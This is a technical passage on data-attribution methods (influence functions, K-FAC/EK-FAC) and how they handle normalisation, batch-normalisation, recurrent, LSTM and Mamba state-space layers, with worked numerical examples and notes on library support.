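The length of W also has little to do with the influence of an image. A plain gradient step is orthogonal to W, so by Pythagoras it always makes W longer, while weight decay makes it shorter. The final length therefore depends largely on the learning rate, the strength of the decay and the number of steps.

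Weight decay creates a further difficulty. The derivation of the influence formula assumed that training had reached a point where the gradient of the objective is zero. With weight decay, no such point exists for these weights unless W is zero, because the gradient of the penalty is parallel to W and the gradient of the loss is perpendicular to it, so the two cannot cancel.

Setting λ separately for each layer, in proportion to its curvature, solves the damping problem. Liu, Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.1 times each layer's mean eigenvalue when they test EK-FAC against retraining. Liu, Serrà and colleagues damp each of K-FAC's two matrices by the same fraction of its mean eigenvalue. If the weights grow by a factor of α, the eigenvalues and the damping both shrink by a factor of α², so the layer's contribution does not change.

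One can also fix the length of the weights. In 2018 experiments, Osawa and colleagues rescaled each layer's weights after every step to stop them growing, using a length that depends only on the layer's number of outputs. For attribution, one could rescale a trained network in the same way before computing gradients, as long as the invariance holds. Their training setup needed 8 to 32 times more damping for the scales and shifts than for other layers, so a single λ for the whole network is probably a poor choice even when the weights have a fixed length.

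### When the invariance is exact

The argument holds only if α multiplies everything that enters the normalisation, including the layer's bias if it has one. Under LayerNorm, all rows of W must be scaled together. GroupNorm normalises each group of channels separately, so each group's filters can be scaled independently, and a layer with 32 groups has 32 null directions. With InstanceNorm, each filter has its own null direction.

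A residual connection usually breaks the scale invariance. Most transformers add a layer's output to a running sum and normalise the sum, so doubling one layer's weights doubles only one of its terms. If every term were scaled by the same factor, including the embeddings, the normalised result would stay the same. But this rescaling changes weights in many layers at once, and a method that treats each layer separately cannot represent it. The invariance holds most clearly for convolutions followed directly by GroupNorm. A ReLU between the two preserves it, because doubling the ReLU's input doubles its output, but smoother activation functions such as GELU lack this property.

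The invariance is also slightly inexact in practice, because implementations add a small constant, often 0.00001, to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The constant has little effect when the variance is near 1, but when the variance is itself 0.00001, the normalised values have a standard deviation of 0.71 instead of 1, and doubling the weights raises their standard deviation to 0.89.

LayerNorm has another set of null directions because it subtracts the mean. Adding the same row vector to every row of W shifts all outputs at a position by the same amount, and the normalisation removes this shift. The gradients with respect to these outputs therefore sum to zero at every position. K-FAC captures these null directions exactly, because its matrix S is an average of products of these gradients and so has zero curvature in the direction (1, 1, …, 1).

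### Leaving normalisation parameters out

Many attribution studies leave out scales and shifts. Grosse and colleagues held them fixed in their language models, and Liu, Zhou and colleagues included only the attention and multilayer perceptron layers in their speed tests. The usual justification is that scales and shifts make up a small share of a model's parameters. ResNet-50, for example, normalises 26,560 channels and so has 53,120 scales and shifts, about 0.2% of its 25.6 million parameters.

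The scales and shifts in normalisation layers are a small share of a network's parameters, but they may account for a larger share of the influence. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) froze all other weights of convolutional networks at their random initial values and trained only the scales and shifts. The networks performed surprisingly well, in part because they learned to disable about a third of the random features. This shows that these few parameters can store much of what a network learns when nothing else can change. The scales and shifts may contribute much less in an ordinary network, where the other weights are also trained.

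In some transformers, there is a better argument than size for leaving the scale out. Suppose RMSNorm feeds directly into a linear layer with weights W. Doubling γ_c has the same effect on the network as doubling column c of W, and it follows that

γ_c ∂L/∂γ_c = Σ_i W_{ic} ∂L/∂W_{ic}

For example, let γ_c = 0.5 and x̂_c = 3, let the column be (2, −1), and let the next layer's output gradients be (1, 4). The column's gradient is 1.5·(1, 4) = (1.5, 6), so the right side is 2·1.5 − 1·6 = −3. On the left, the gradient at the normalisation layer's output is 2·1 − 1·4 = −2, so the scale's gradient is −2·3 = −6, and multiplying it by γ_c also gives −3.

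The gradient of the scale γ can thus be computed from the next layer's weights and their gradient. With the full curvature matrix for the whole network and negligible damping, adding γ would leave the scores unchanged. K-FAC adds a separate term for each layer, so including γ would count the same change in the network's behaviour twice, and leaving it out may be better.

This requires the attribution to include the next layer. If several linear layers take the same normalised output as input, as the query, key and value layers of attention do, the sum must include all of them. A study that covers only the multilayer perceptron omits any influence that passes through the normalisation before attention.

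The argument is weaker for image classifiers, where a ReLU usually follows the normalisation. The next convolution can reproduce the effect of doubling γ_c and β_c together, since this only doubles the ReLU's output, but not the effect of changing the ratio of β_c to γ_c, which determines the pixels where the channel is active. A large negative β_c, for instance, can switch a channel off completely. Omitting these parameters from the influence calculation for a convolutional network therefore discards information that the other layers do not contain.

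The effect of this on attribution accuracy is unknown. Liu, Serrà and colleagues ran ablations of five parts of their method, including the quantity they differentiate and the type of curvature matrix, but no ablation removed only the normalisation parameters. The experiment would take little extra compute for anyone who already has a set of retrained models, because the total score is a sum over layers and the same models could be used to compute the LDS with and without the normalisation terms. The extra gradients would increase the storage needed for uncompressed gradients by about 0.2%.

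## Batch normalisation

Layer and group normalisation compute their mean and standard deviation from one example. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, computes them for each channel from all the images in the training batch. An image's activations and gradient therefore depend on the other images in its batch.

Every formula so far assumes that the training loss is a sum of terms, each of which depends on one example. Batch normalisation changes the network's output for input x_i from f(x_i, θ) to F_i(x₁, …, x_B, θ), where B is the number of images in the batch. The loss still has one term per image, but each term now depends on the whole batch, so deleting an image removes its own term and changes all the others in the batch.

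Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in *Batch Normalization* (2015). They wanted the layer's output at inference to depend only on the input, so they replaced the batch's mean and variance with fixed estimates averaged over many training batches. Most current code instead updates a running average after every training step. The layer thus has a training mode, which uses the batch's statistics, and an evaluation mode, which uses the stored ones.

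### Three gradients for one example

Consider a layer with a single weight w = 1 and a batch with the inputs 1 and 3. The layer's outputs are w and 3w, with mean 2w and standard deviation w, so in training mode the normalised outputs are −1 and 1 for any positive w. The gradient with respect to w is therefore zero, whatever the loss. In evaluation mode, the stored mean of 2 and variance of 1 stay fixed, so the normalised outputs are w − 2 and 3w − 2. These match the training-mode outputs at w = 1 but change with w at rates of 1 and 3, so the gradient is generally not zero.

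In training mode, the gradient of example i can be defined in two ways. Attribution libraries usually use hooks, small functions attached to a layer, to record the input factor a_i and the output-gradient factor g_i during backpropagation. The first definition, the hook share, is the product g_i a_iᵀ. With batch normalisation, g_i is the derivative of the whole batch's loss, because example i's activation shifts the statistics that normalise the other examples. The second definition, the own-loss gradient, is the derivative of example i's loss alone, within the same batch. It includes the effect of the weights on the other examples' activations, because these affect how the layer normalises example i.

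Both are zero in a batch of two, so telling them apart requires a larger batch. The inputs 1, 1, 3 and 3 have the same mean and variance as before. Suppose that only the first example's loss depends on its normalised output, with a derivative of 1.

| Example | Input | Hook share | Own-loss gradient | Evaluation-mode gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
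| Third | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the first example's output by a small δ raises the batch mean by δ/4 and lowers the standard deviation by δ/4, so the normalised output rises by only δ/2. Raising the second example's output by δ lowers the first example's normalised output by δ/2, which is why the second example has a hook share of −0.5 even though its own loss is flat.

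Hook shares and own-loss gradients both add up to the batch gradient, here 0, so one cannot tell from the sum which of them a program has computed. In *Structural implications of batch normalization*, a note on how the layer affects gradient software, Dangel calls the own-loss gradients per-component gradients. He points out that their average is still the batch gradient, but that it is unclear how to interpret higher moments such as their variance. This problem directly affects EK-FAC's corrected eigenvalues, which are averages of squared gradients.

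The own-loss gradient also lacks the compact form of a linear layer's gradient. Even in a layer that receives one vector per example, it is a sum of outer products over the whole batch, up to 512 for a batch of 512. Computing it for every image in the batch requires 512 backward passes, each through all 512 images.

Evaluation mode looks like a mere convenience by comparison, but it has some justification. Let u_i be the loss gradient at the normalisation layer's output, γ the learned scale, σ the standard deviation and x̂_i the normalised input. Backpropagation through the batch statistics gives

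g_i = (γ/σ) [u_i − mean(u) − x̂_i mean(u x̂)]

while evaluation mode gives only (γ/σ) u_i. Up to a constant, the two means are the gradients of the learned shift and scale. If training uses the whole dataset as one batch and reaches a minimum, both gradients are zero and the hook share equals the evaluation-mode gradient. In practice, small batches and weight decay on the scale and shift keep the means away from zero, so the two gradients agree only approximately.

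### What evaluation mode leaves out

Gradients computed in evaluation mode treat the stored mean and variance as constants, which ignores both the effect of removing an image on these statistics and their dependence on the weights during training. In training mode, batch normalisation has the scale invariance derived for group normalisation, so the gradient with respect to each filter's weights is orthogonal to those weights. With fixed statistics, doubling the weights changes the output, and the gradient gains a component along them.

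Both omissions appear in a dataset of 100 inputs, half of them 1 and half 3. With w = 1 and no learned scale or shift, a query with input 4 has the normalised output 2. Removing one of the 3s and retraining cannot change w, because the training loss does not depend on it. But the stored mean falls from 2 to about 1.99, and the query's output rises by about 0.01.

An influence function computed in evaluation mode predicts the wrong change. The query gradient is 4, the removed example's gradient is 3u, where u is its loss gradient, and the curvature for squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Without damping, the predicted change is 4·3u/(5·100) = 0.024u, which is 0.024 if u is 1 and −0.024 if u is −1. The true change is 0.01 in both cases.

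This is an extreme case, because the layer's only weight lies entirely in the direction that has no effect on the output in training mode. A filter with 576 weights has one such direction and 575 others, so the false component probably matters much less in a real layer. Omitting the effect on the stored statistics is harder to justify, because a larger dataset does not make that effect smaller relative to ordinary influence. Both shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the size of the dataset.

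*Four Things Everyone Should Know to Improve Batch Normalization* (2019) identifies another difference, which is that an example no longer contributes to the statistics that normalise it at inference. In training, an outlier shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. When n values are normalised together, none can exceed √(n − 1), which is 1.73 for a batch of four. Evaluation mode has no such limit, so an unusual training image may have larger activations and a larger gradient than it ever had in training. The limit is looser for convolutions because every pixel counts as a value. With 512 images and 32×32 outputs, it is about 724.

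The running average makes the stored statistics depend on the order of the batches. With PyTorch's default setting, each new batch has a weight of 0.1, and batches more than 44 steps old together account for less than 1% of the stored mean. Training on 50,000 images in batches of 512 takes 98 steps per pass over the data, so more than half of the images have almost no direct effect on the final statistics, only because of when they last appeared. Averaging over training runs with different data orders evens out these differences between images, so the average over the whole dataset is a reasonable substitute for the running average.

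### Treating the statistics as estimated quantities

*A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (Deng, Tang and Ma, 2024) gives a general method for losses that do not split into one term per example. It replaces the example's gradient with the gradient of the whole training loss minus the gradient of the same loss computed without the example. When the loss does split, this difference is just the gradient of the example's own term, so the method reduces to the usual formula.

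Deng and colleagues compared the method with leave-one-out retraining on three kinds of model. For Cox regression, which predicts survival times, the correlations were 0.997 and 0.943 on two datasets. For ranking models they were 0.823 and 0.906. For embeddings of the nodes in a small social network the correlation was only 0.407, but two sets of retraining runs with different seeds had a correlation of just 0.419 with each other, so the method could hardly have scored higher. These results are encouraging for shallow models, but none of the models contained batch normalisation. In a batch-normalised network, the losses on the remaining examples don't cancel, so they would all have to be recomputed for each removal.

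A derivative can replace this subtraction. The formulas below are a derivation for an idealised case, a network trained to a minimum with the whole dataset as one batch, and not a tested method. Let φ contain all the stored means and variances, and let c_i be the rate at which φ changes as example i loses weight while θ stays fixed. For a channel with output s_i on that example,

dm/dε = (m − s_i)/N  and  dv/dε = (v − (s_i − m)²)/N

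where m and v are the channel's mean and variance. (In a convolution, s_i and the squared deviation are averages over the image's pixels.) If b is the gradient of the average training loss with respect to φ, the weights move at the rate

dθ/dε = H⁻¹ [(1/N) ∇ℓ_i − ∇(bᵀc_i)]

and the query's output changes by

change in f ≈ ∇fᵀ dθ/dε + (∂f/∂φ)ᵀ c_i

Here ℓ_i is example i's loss, and H and every ∇ account for how the statistics change with the weights, as they do in training mode. The term with b appears because removing example i changes how the layer normalises the other examples. The last term is the direct effect of the new statistics on the query. In the dataset of 100 inputs, it is the only nonzero term and gives exactly 0.01.

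In a deeper network, a change in one layer's statistics also shifts the inputs of later layers, so one has to propagate c_i forward through the network. The extra storage is still small, because the network stores only one statistic for each learned scale or shift.

The outer-product form still applies too. Let q = H⁻¹∇f. The dot product of q with the own-loss gradient ∇ℓ_i equals the dot product of q with the evaluation-mode gradient, plus the dot product of two short vectors: the rate at which the statistics change as the weights move along q, and the derivative of ℓ_i with respect to the statistics. At the minimum b is zero, so the terms with c_i also reduce to products of short vectors. Each query requires extra passes over the training data, but does not require building the own-loss gradients.

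The curvature is a bigger obstacle. In the batch of 1, 1, 3 and 3, the exact training-mode curvature for w is zero. Suppose the loss gradients at the four normalised outputs are independently 1 or −1 at random. K-FAC then multiplies the average squared input, 5, by the average squared value of g, 0.5, which gives 2.5. EK-FAC also gives 2.5 if it averages the squared hook shares, because this leaves out the cross-terms between examples. However, Dangel shows that the Gauss-Newton matrix of a batch-normalised network is still a sum with one term per output, so software can compute its exact diagonal in the usual way, even though no term belongs to a single example.

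### Folding the layer into the convolution

In evaluation mode, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a constant and adds another constant. *Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (2026) describes this as a reparameterisation of the preceding layer's weights and bias. One can therefore merge the two layers. For example, suppose a layer with weight 4 and no bias is followed by batch normalisation with a stored mean of 6, a stored standard deviation of 2, a scale of 3 and a shift of 1. The combined output is 3(4x − 6)/2 + 1 = 6x − 8, so a single layer with weight 6 and bias −8 can replace both.

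Folding requires the convolution's output to go only into the normalisation layer. The folded layer is an ordinary convolution with a bias, which any K-FAC library can handle. Folding also prevents some double counting, because in the unfolded network increasing γ has the same effect on the output as scaling up the filter's weights and adjusting β.

Folding batch normalisation into a layer's weights leaves the predictions unchanged but alters the effect of damping. Folding multiplies each channel's weights by its own k = γ/σ, so damping of λ on the folded weights is equivalent to damping of k²λ on the original weights. For λ = 0.01 and γ = 1, the effective damping is 1 for a channel with a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.0001 for a channel with a standard deviation of 10. If the original curvature in some direction is 0.1 for both channels, the inverse of the damped curvature is 0.91 for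 the first and 9.99 for the second. Without folding, it would be 9.1 for both.

This is probably an improvement, because damping no longer depends on the arbitrary length of the original filter. Doubling a filter's weights during training also doubles the stored standard deviation, so the folded weights stay the same. EK-FAC's scores also change because rescaling the channels by unequal amounts changes the eigenvectors of the output-gradient matrix. Someone comparing scores from a folded network with published scores from an unfolded one should expect differences even with the same λ.

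### GroupNorm and recorded batches

Training with GroupNorm from the start avoids the coupling. This is the cleanest choice before a network is trained, but it does not help to explain a finished network that uses batch normalisation. Swapping the layers in a trained network changes its activations, so the new network needs its own training, and the resulting scores describe the new network rather than the original.

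One could instead record which images were in each training batch and differentiate through the batch statistics. This reproduces the coupling that occurred in training, but an image has a different gradient in every batch it appeared in, so the method must combine these gradients across training. The hook share would take little compute in each batch, but it is not the effect of removing the image. Measuring that effect would require subtracting the batch's loss without the image from its loss with it, for every image in every batch.

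*Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* uses a fixed reference batch to turn the training-mode network into a function of a single input. The layer normalises every input with the reference batch's statistics, recomputed at the current weights. Differentiating through these statistics would preserve scale invariance. For example, if a positive weight w multiplies the reference inputs 1 and 3, their mean is 2w and their standard deviation is w, so a query of 4 has the normalised output (4w − 2w)/w = 2 for any w. The method is a compromise because an example outside the reference batch still has no effect on the statistics.

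*Batch Renormalization* (2017) corrects each batch-normalised activation during training by a factor r and an offset d, so that the output matches what the moving averages used at inference would give. Backpropagation treats r and d as constants but still passes through the batch's mean and variance. The gradients therefore remain coupled, and the method does not restore a separate gradient for each example.

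### What the libraries permit

Opacus, a library for private training, does not support batch normalisation. According to its error message, reproduced in Opacus' *building image classifier* tutorial, an image's normalised values depend on the rest of its batch, so private training would also need to protect the normalisation statistics. Opacus can automatically replace the layers with GroupNorm. It also accepts InstanceNorm, except in configurations such as those that keep running statistics, according to Opacus' *guide to module validator*. In the forum thread *Opacus framework for Multilabel multiclass classification problem*, a respondent warns a user with a DenseNet image classifier that the replacement may affect performance.

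BackPACK is a library that extracts per-example gradients and curvature from backpropagation. Its *Supported models* page describes the individual gradient as ill-defined for batch normalisation, and its *First-order extensions* states that individual gradients, their norms and their variance are meaningful only for networks without batch normalisation.

PyTorch's vmap function can compute the gradients of many examples in parallel, but it raises an error on batch normalisation layers that update their stored statistics. PyTorch's *Patching Batch Norm* (2023) lists several workarounds, including replacing the layer with GroupNorm, switching off the stored statistics and using evaluation mode. Switching off the statistics removes the error but can give the wrong gradient. If vmap processes each image as its own batch, a convolutional network normalises the image by its own pixels, as InstanceNorm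 does, and the gradient is that of a different function from the one training produced. The page's sample code for the GroupNorm swap mistakenly calls BatchNorm2d, so the number of groups, passed as the second argument, is used as the small constant added to the variance.

The attribution library torch-influence puts the model in evaluation mode, using the constructor in *Source code for torch_influence.base*. It then computes training gradients one example at a time for trainable parameters only, so it includes the layer's scales and shifts but not its stored means and variances. It needs no special formula for batch normalisation because *Source code for torch_influence.modules* computes curvature products by automatic differentiation.

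Kronfluence and the EK-FAC code in curvlinops, a library of curvature matrices, support only linear layers and two-dimensional convolutions. Both therefore omit the scales and shifts of batch normalisation. Folding these parameters into the adjacent layers first would include their effect in the scores without changing either library.

### Experiments on the two modes

The closest thing to an experimental comparison of the two modes comes from reinforcement learning. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies C51, an algorithm that learns partly from targets computed by a copy of its own network. Batch normalisation hurt performance when the copy ran in evaluation mode. When the copy ran in training mode, C51 with batch normalisation clearly outperformed C51 without normalisation, and it also outperformed C51 with LayerNorm.

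The experiment then tested whether outdated statistics were responsible. Before each target computation, an extra pass updated the stored values, giving the current batch a weight of 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. Performance rose with each increase in this weight. The data in reinforcement learning change constantly as the agent learns, so stored statistics probably lag much further behind than they do at the end of ordinary image training. It would still be sensible to recompute them from the training set at the model's final weights before calculating influence scores. This takes at most one forward pass per layer.

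Evaluation-mode gradients also describe a network's training less well when the training batches were very small. *Towards Stabilizing Batch Statistics in Backward Propagation of Batch Normalization* (2020) tracked one layer of ResNet-50 during training on ImageNet and found that statistics from batches of 2 were much less stable than those from batches of 32. The statistics that normalise very small batches during training therefore differ a lot from the stored values used in evaluation mode.

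*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) compares networks with and without batch normalisation, using the length of each example's gradient as a measure of influence. In networks with batch normalisation, mislabelled images had much longer gradients than clean ones, and their gradients were also longer than in networks without it. Comparing gradient lengths within one network is useful for finding bad labels, but differences between networks are harder to interpret. In a scale-invariant layer, gradient length depends on the size of the weights, and the measure has no inverse-curvature term to correct for this.

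## Recurrent layers

Batch normalisation makes the examples in a batch depend on one another. In a recurrent layer, the dependence is between the time steps of a single example, so each example has a well-defined gradient again. The layer reads a sequence x₁, …, x_T and updates a state h_t at every step:

s_t = W_h h_{t−1} + W_x x_t  and  h_t = φ(s_t)

where φ is a nonlinearity such as tanh. Both matrices stay the same throughout, so a time step is a position in the same sense as a location in an image. The difference is that the output at one position is an input to the next.

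### Backpropagation through time

Let g_t be the gradient of the example's whole loss with respect to s_t. Changing s_t affects any prediction the network makes at step t and, through the state, everything after it. Backpropagation through time starts at the last step and works backwards to collect both effects:

g_t = φ′(s_t) ⊙ (d_t + W_hᵀ g_{t+1})

Here d_t is the gradient at h_t from that step's own prediction, ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry, and g_{T+1} is zero. Once every g_t is known, the weight gradients are the familiar sums of outer products:

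∇L = Σ_t g_t h_{t−1}ᵀ for W_h  and  ∇L = Σ_t g_t x_tᵀ for W_x

Both are exact. For example, suppose a single recurrent weight w = 2 has no nonlinearity, no inputs and a starting state of 1. Two steps give the states 2 and 4. If the loss is the final state, it equals w² and its gradient is 2w = 4. Backpropagation gives g₂ = 1 and g₁ = 2, and multiplying each by the previous state and summing gives the same gradient, 2·1 + 1·2 = 4.

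Long sequences need a lot of memory, so training code often truncates the backward pass after a fixed number of steps. In this example, truncating it after one step would set g₁ to 0 and give a gradient of 2. Some language models carry the state over from one segment of text to the next. A segment's loss then depends on earlier segments and would change if one of them were removed, much as removing an image changes the other images' losses in a batch-normalised network. Influence scores are easier to interpret if each example starts from a fixed state and the backward pass covers the whole example.

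*Natural continual learning* (2021), which trains recurrent networks on several tasks in turn, stacks the previous state and the current input into one vector z_t, and combines their weight matrices W_h and W_x into one matrix W. The gradient with respect to W is then Σ_t g_t z_tᵀ. This also helps attribution, because K-FAC discards curvature between layers and would lose the curvature between W_h and W_x if it treated them as separate layers.

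The same form covers an LSTM, a recurrent layer with gates that control what enters and leaves its memory. At each step, one matrix multiplication computes the values that determine three gates and a candidate for the new memory. The memory then changes by

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ n_t

where f_t is the forget gate, i_t the input gate and n_t the candidate. The output gate determines how much of c_t passes into h_t. The update has no weights of its own, so it complicates the calculation of g_t but not the final sum. The only change is that g_t has four blocks, one for each gate and one for the candidate. Some older LSTMs add "peephole" weights that connect each memory entry directly to its gates. Those have an entrywise gradient, like a normalisation layer's scale.

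With 512 inputs and a state of 512, z_t has 1,024 entries and g_t has 2,048. The full gradient has about 2.1 million entries, so the factors take less storage for sequences of up to 682 steps. At 100 steps, they are almost seven times smaller than the full gradient. LoGra's two projections also work unchanged, since they only require the gradient to be a sum of outer products.

### Fused kernels and repeated calls

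In practice, g_t is harder to obtain than in theory. PyTorch's LSTM layer normally passes the entire sequence to one fused GPU routine, which is fast because it never returns to Python between steps. The routine computes the gradients at the gates' outputs internally and doesn't return them. A hook on the layer can record the inputs and states, but the gradient it receives at the states includes only contributions from outside the layer.

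Opacus avoids the problem by reimplementing the LSTM to run step by step, using linear layers that hooks can access. A special linear class sums each example's gradient over the repeated calls. This is slower than the fused routine but gives the correct per-example gradient.

Code has to sum a recurrent weight's gradient contributions over all time steps before taking the dot product between two examples. Suppose the weight receives a contribution of 1 at the first step and −1 at the second in each example. Both gradients are 0, so their dot product is 0. If the code instead treats each step as a separate layer and adds the products, it gets 1·1 + (−1)(−1) = 2, because it leaves out the two products between different steps, which contribute −2. The per-step sum can also be too small. If all T steps contribute 1 in both examples, the true product is T², but the per-step sum is only T. The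 per-step sum would be right only for a network with a separate copy of the weights at every step.

dattri-LLM's supported layer types don't include recurrent layers, so a fused LSTM gets the whole-batch fallback, which gives per-example gradients only when the batch size is one. These gradients are slow to collect, but they already include every cross-step term.

The library handles an LSTM unrolled into linear layers differently. Liu, Zhou and colleagues explain that it tracks repeated calls of a layer within a training step as separate virtual layers. Adding up the scores of those virtual layers, as one does for ordinary layers, would give 2 instead of 0 in the example above. Joining the factors from all the calls into one list of T positions before scoring restores the missing terms. Before using the library on an unrolled network, it helps to compare a few gradient norms with those from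 batches of one, which would reveal the error.

Virtual layers would also change the curvature. K-FAC would fit a separate pair of matrices for each step, so a sequence of 100 steps would need 100 pairs, and it would drop all curvature between steps.

### Independence across time

The exact curvature block has the same form as a convolution's:

E[Σ_t Σ_s z_t z_sᵀ ⊗ g_t g_sᵀ]

For a recurrent matrix with a 512-dimensional state, this block has about 69 billion entries, and forming it takes T² products per example. Martens, Ba and Johnson (2018) developed K-FAC approximations for this case in *Kronecker-factored Curvature Approximations for Recurrent Neural Networks*. *Natural continual learning* derives the simplest one from the three assumptions that Grosse and Martens made for convolutions, applied to time steps instead of spatial locations.

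The first, that the inputs z are uncorrelated with the output gradients g, costs nothing in a network with linear dynamics. With homogeneity as well, only the lag τ between two steps matters. If A_τ and S_τ are the average products of inputs and of output gradients at that lag, the block becomes

Σ_τ (T − |τ|) A_τ ⊗ S_τ

because T − |τ| pairs of steps have lag τ. The last assumption removes every lag except zero, which leaves T·A₀ ⊗ S₀. If sequences differ in length, the average length replaces T.

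Eschenhagen and colleagues identify the result as K-FAC-expand. But dropping the other lags is much harder to defend here than in a convolution, where the outputs at neighbouring positions don't feed each other. In a recurrent layer, the backward formula computes g_t from g_{t+1}, and the inputs are correlated as well because the layer computes each state from the previous one.

A one-weight example shows roughly how large the error is. Let the inputs and the output gradients each have variance 1, and let the correlation between steps k apart be 0.9ᵏ for both. This is roughly what a linear recurrent network with w = 0.9 produces in the middle of a long sequence of random inputs with a prediction at every step. The product of the two correlations at lag k is 0.81ᵏ, and summing this product over all lags gives the exact curvature.

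| Steps | Exact curvature | K-FAC-expand | K-FAC-reduce | Long-sequence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 146 | 20 | 123 | 191 |
| 100 | 908 | 100 | 296 | 953 |
| 1,000 | 9,481 | 1,000 | 354 | 9,526 |

For long sequences, the exact value approaches T(1 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.81), which is 9.5 times the K-FAC-expand estimate. The same factor appears in the linear network if the only loss comes at the end. K-FAC-reduce is close to the exact value at 20 steps but far too small at 1,000, because it first averages the inputs over the whole sequence, which cancels their fluctuations.

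The factor depends strongly on how quickly the correlations fade, and is only 1.7 with 0.5 in place of 0.9. If a layer has one slow unit and one fast unit, K-FAC-expand underestimates the curvature of the slow unit's weight on itself by a factor of 9.5 and that of the fast unit's by 1.7. Without damping, an influence score then exaggerates the slow unit's contribution nearly six times as much as the fast unit's. This can change the ranking of training examples, because they differ in how much they affect each unit's weight.

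Recurrent layers generally don't meet the conditions under which K-FAC-expand or K-FAC-reduce is exact. K-FAC-expand's conditions rule out any effect of earlier steps on later predictions, but producing that effect is the purpose of a recurrent layer. A classifier that reads only the final state has the single loss term that suits K-FAC-reduce, but its prediction doesn't respond equally to every step. With w = 0.9, the output ten steps before the last has only 0.35 times as much effect on the prediction as the last one.

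### A linear-Gaussian chain

Martens and colleagues also give approximations that keep the correlation over time. They treat an example's gradient contributions as a chain. Writing v_t for the contribution z_t ⊗ g_t, *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), a review of optimisation algorithms for neural networks, gives the model as

v_t = Ψ v_{t−1} + ε_t

where Ψ is a fixed transition matrix and the ε_t are independent Gaussian noise. The eigenvalues of Ψ must be smaller than 1 in absolute value, so that correlations die out. If V₀ is the average of v_t v_tᵀ, the average product of contributions τ steps apart is Ψ^τ V₀. The statistics at lags 0 and 1 therefore determine all the others, and one can sum the series over lags and invert it without visiting T² pairs.

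This would still be impractical if Ψ had a row for every weight. But if the statistics at lags 0 and 1 are both Kronecker products, then so is Ψ:

Ψ = (A₁A₀⁻¹) ⊗ (S₁S₀⁻¹)

The method then needs four matrices, each the size of A or S, instead of two. The additional computation comes from multiplying and decomposing these small matrices. Fitting takes longer than with K-FAC-expand, but the extra memory is modest and doesn't depend on sequence length.

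Getting a usable inverse from the sum takes one more simplification, and Martens and colleagues offer two options. One assumes that the transition matrix is symmetric, and the other uses a limiting formula. In the one-weight case, the matrix is always symmetric, and the chain reproduces the exact column of the table because correlations fall by a constant factor per step. Symmetry can fail in a network whose state oscillates, because the statistics one step forward then differ from those one step back. For the one-weight case, the table's last column gives the result of a long-sequence limit, which is 30% too high at 20 steps and 5% too high at 100.

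Martens and colleagues report that, as an optimiser, the method significantly outperformed Adam and stochastic gradient descent with momentum on several difficult recurrent tasks. *Towards Guided Descent* reports that it needed 10 to 20 times fewer iterations to reach a comparable training loss, on language modelling with the Penn Treebank and on differentiable neural computers, which are recurrent networks with an external memory. Each iteration takes longer than a step of Adam, however, so running time does not fall by the same factor.

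*Natural continual learning* provides evidence a little closer to attribution. Its method multiplies gradients by the inverse of the simplest approximation, which assumes independence across time, to learn a new task without disturbing old ones. It outperformed plain weight regularisation, most clearly in recurrent networks and when the network was not given the task's identity. So even this approximation can identify weight directions that matter. The paper also compares the approximation with the exact matrix, but in a linear network, where the first of the three assumptions holds by construction.

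For influence scores, EK-FAC is probably a more practical fix than the chain, because its corrected eigenvalues include correlations at every lag without modelling how they decay. If the fast and slow units above are independent, the eigenvectors are already correct and the correction recovers the exact curvature. In general, the chain could still provide better eigenvectors than EK-FAC's. Virtual layers would undo the correction because they treat the steps separately.

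### State-space layers

Many recent sequence models replace the LSTM with a state-space layer, whose state changes linearly from step to step. In Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, each entry of the state follows

h_t = α_t h_{t−1} + Δ_t B_t x_t  with  α_t = exp(−Δ_t a)

The decay rate a is a learned parameter. The step size Δ_t determines how far the state moves at each token. The layer uses each token to compute Δ_t, B_t and the weights that read out the state. Most of the layer's parameters are ordinary linear weights, based on a count for the smallest released model.

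| Parameters of one Mamba layer (width 768) | Number | Per-example gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output projections | 3,538,944 | Sum of outer products |
| Projections that produce B, the readout and the step size | 198,144 | Sum of outer products |
| Depthwise convolution of width 4 | 7,680 | Five numbers per channel |
| Decay rates | 24,576 | Entrywise products, summed over steps |
| Skip weights, which pass the input straight to the output | 1,536 | Entrywise products, summed over steps |

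With g_t now standing for the loss gradient at h_t, the decay rate's gradient is

∂L/∂a = −Σ_t Δ_t α_t g_t h_{t−1}

For example, suppose a state starts at 4 and halves at each of two steps, with a step size of 1 and no input. The loss is the final state, which is 1. Then g₂ = 1, g₁ = 0.5 and the previous states are 4 and 2, so the gradient is −0.5·(0.5·4 + 1·2) = −2. Differentiating the loss directly, written as 4e^{−2a}, also gives −2.

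Like the scale of a normalisation layer, each decay rate acts on a single entry, so K-FAC has nothing to factorise and the summed gradient is small enough to store directly. Each of the 1,536 channels has 16 decay rates, so storing a full 16×16 curvature block per channel takes about 393,000 numbers. Decay rates and skip weights make up only 0.7% of the layer, but the decay rates determine how long the state retains information, so leaving them out discards any influence an example has on retention.

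Whether the step size has an outer-product gradient depends on the layer. In S4, an earlier state-space layer, the step size is a learned parameter of each channel and does not. In Mamba, the step size is the output of a linear layer, whose weights have the usual outer-product gradient.

S4 uses the same decay and step size for every token, so software can run the whole layer as one long convolution. The convolutional formula then gives an exact gradient for each kernel entry, but these entries are not free parameters. In a simple version, the kernel is c·b, c·α·b, c·α²·b and so on, and the gradients for α, b and c must be computed from the kernel gradient with the chain rule. Applying K-FAC to the kernel as if it were an ordinary convolution would measure curvature for the kernel entries instead of for α, b and c.

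The original Mamba code has a fast path that passes several weight matrices directly to a fused GPU kernel without calling the linear layers they belong to, so hooks on those layers record nothing. Collecting the factors requires a slower implementation that calls each layer normally.

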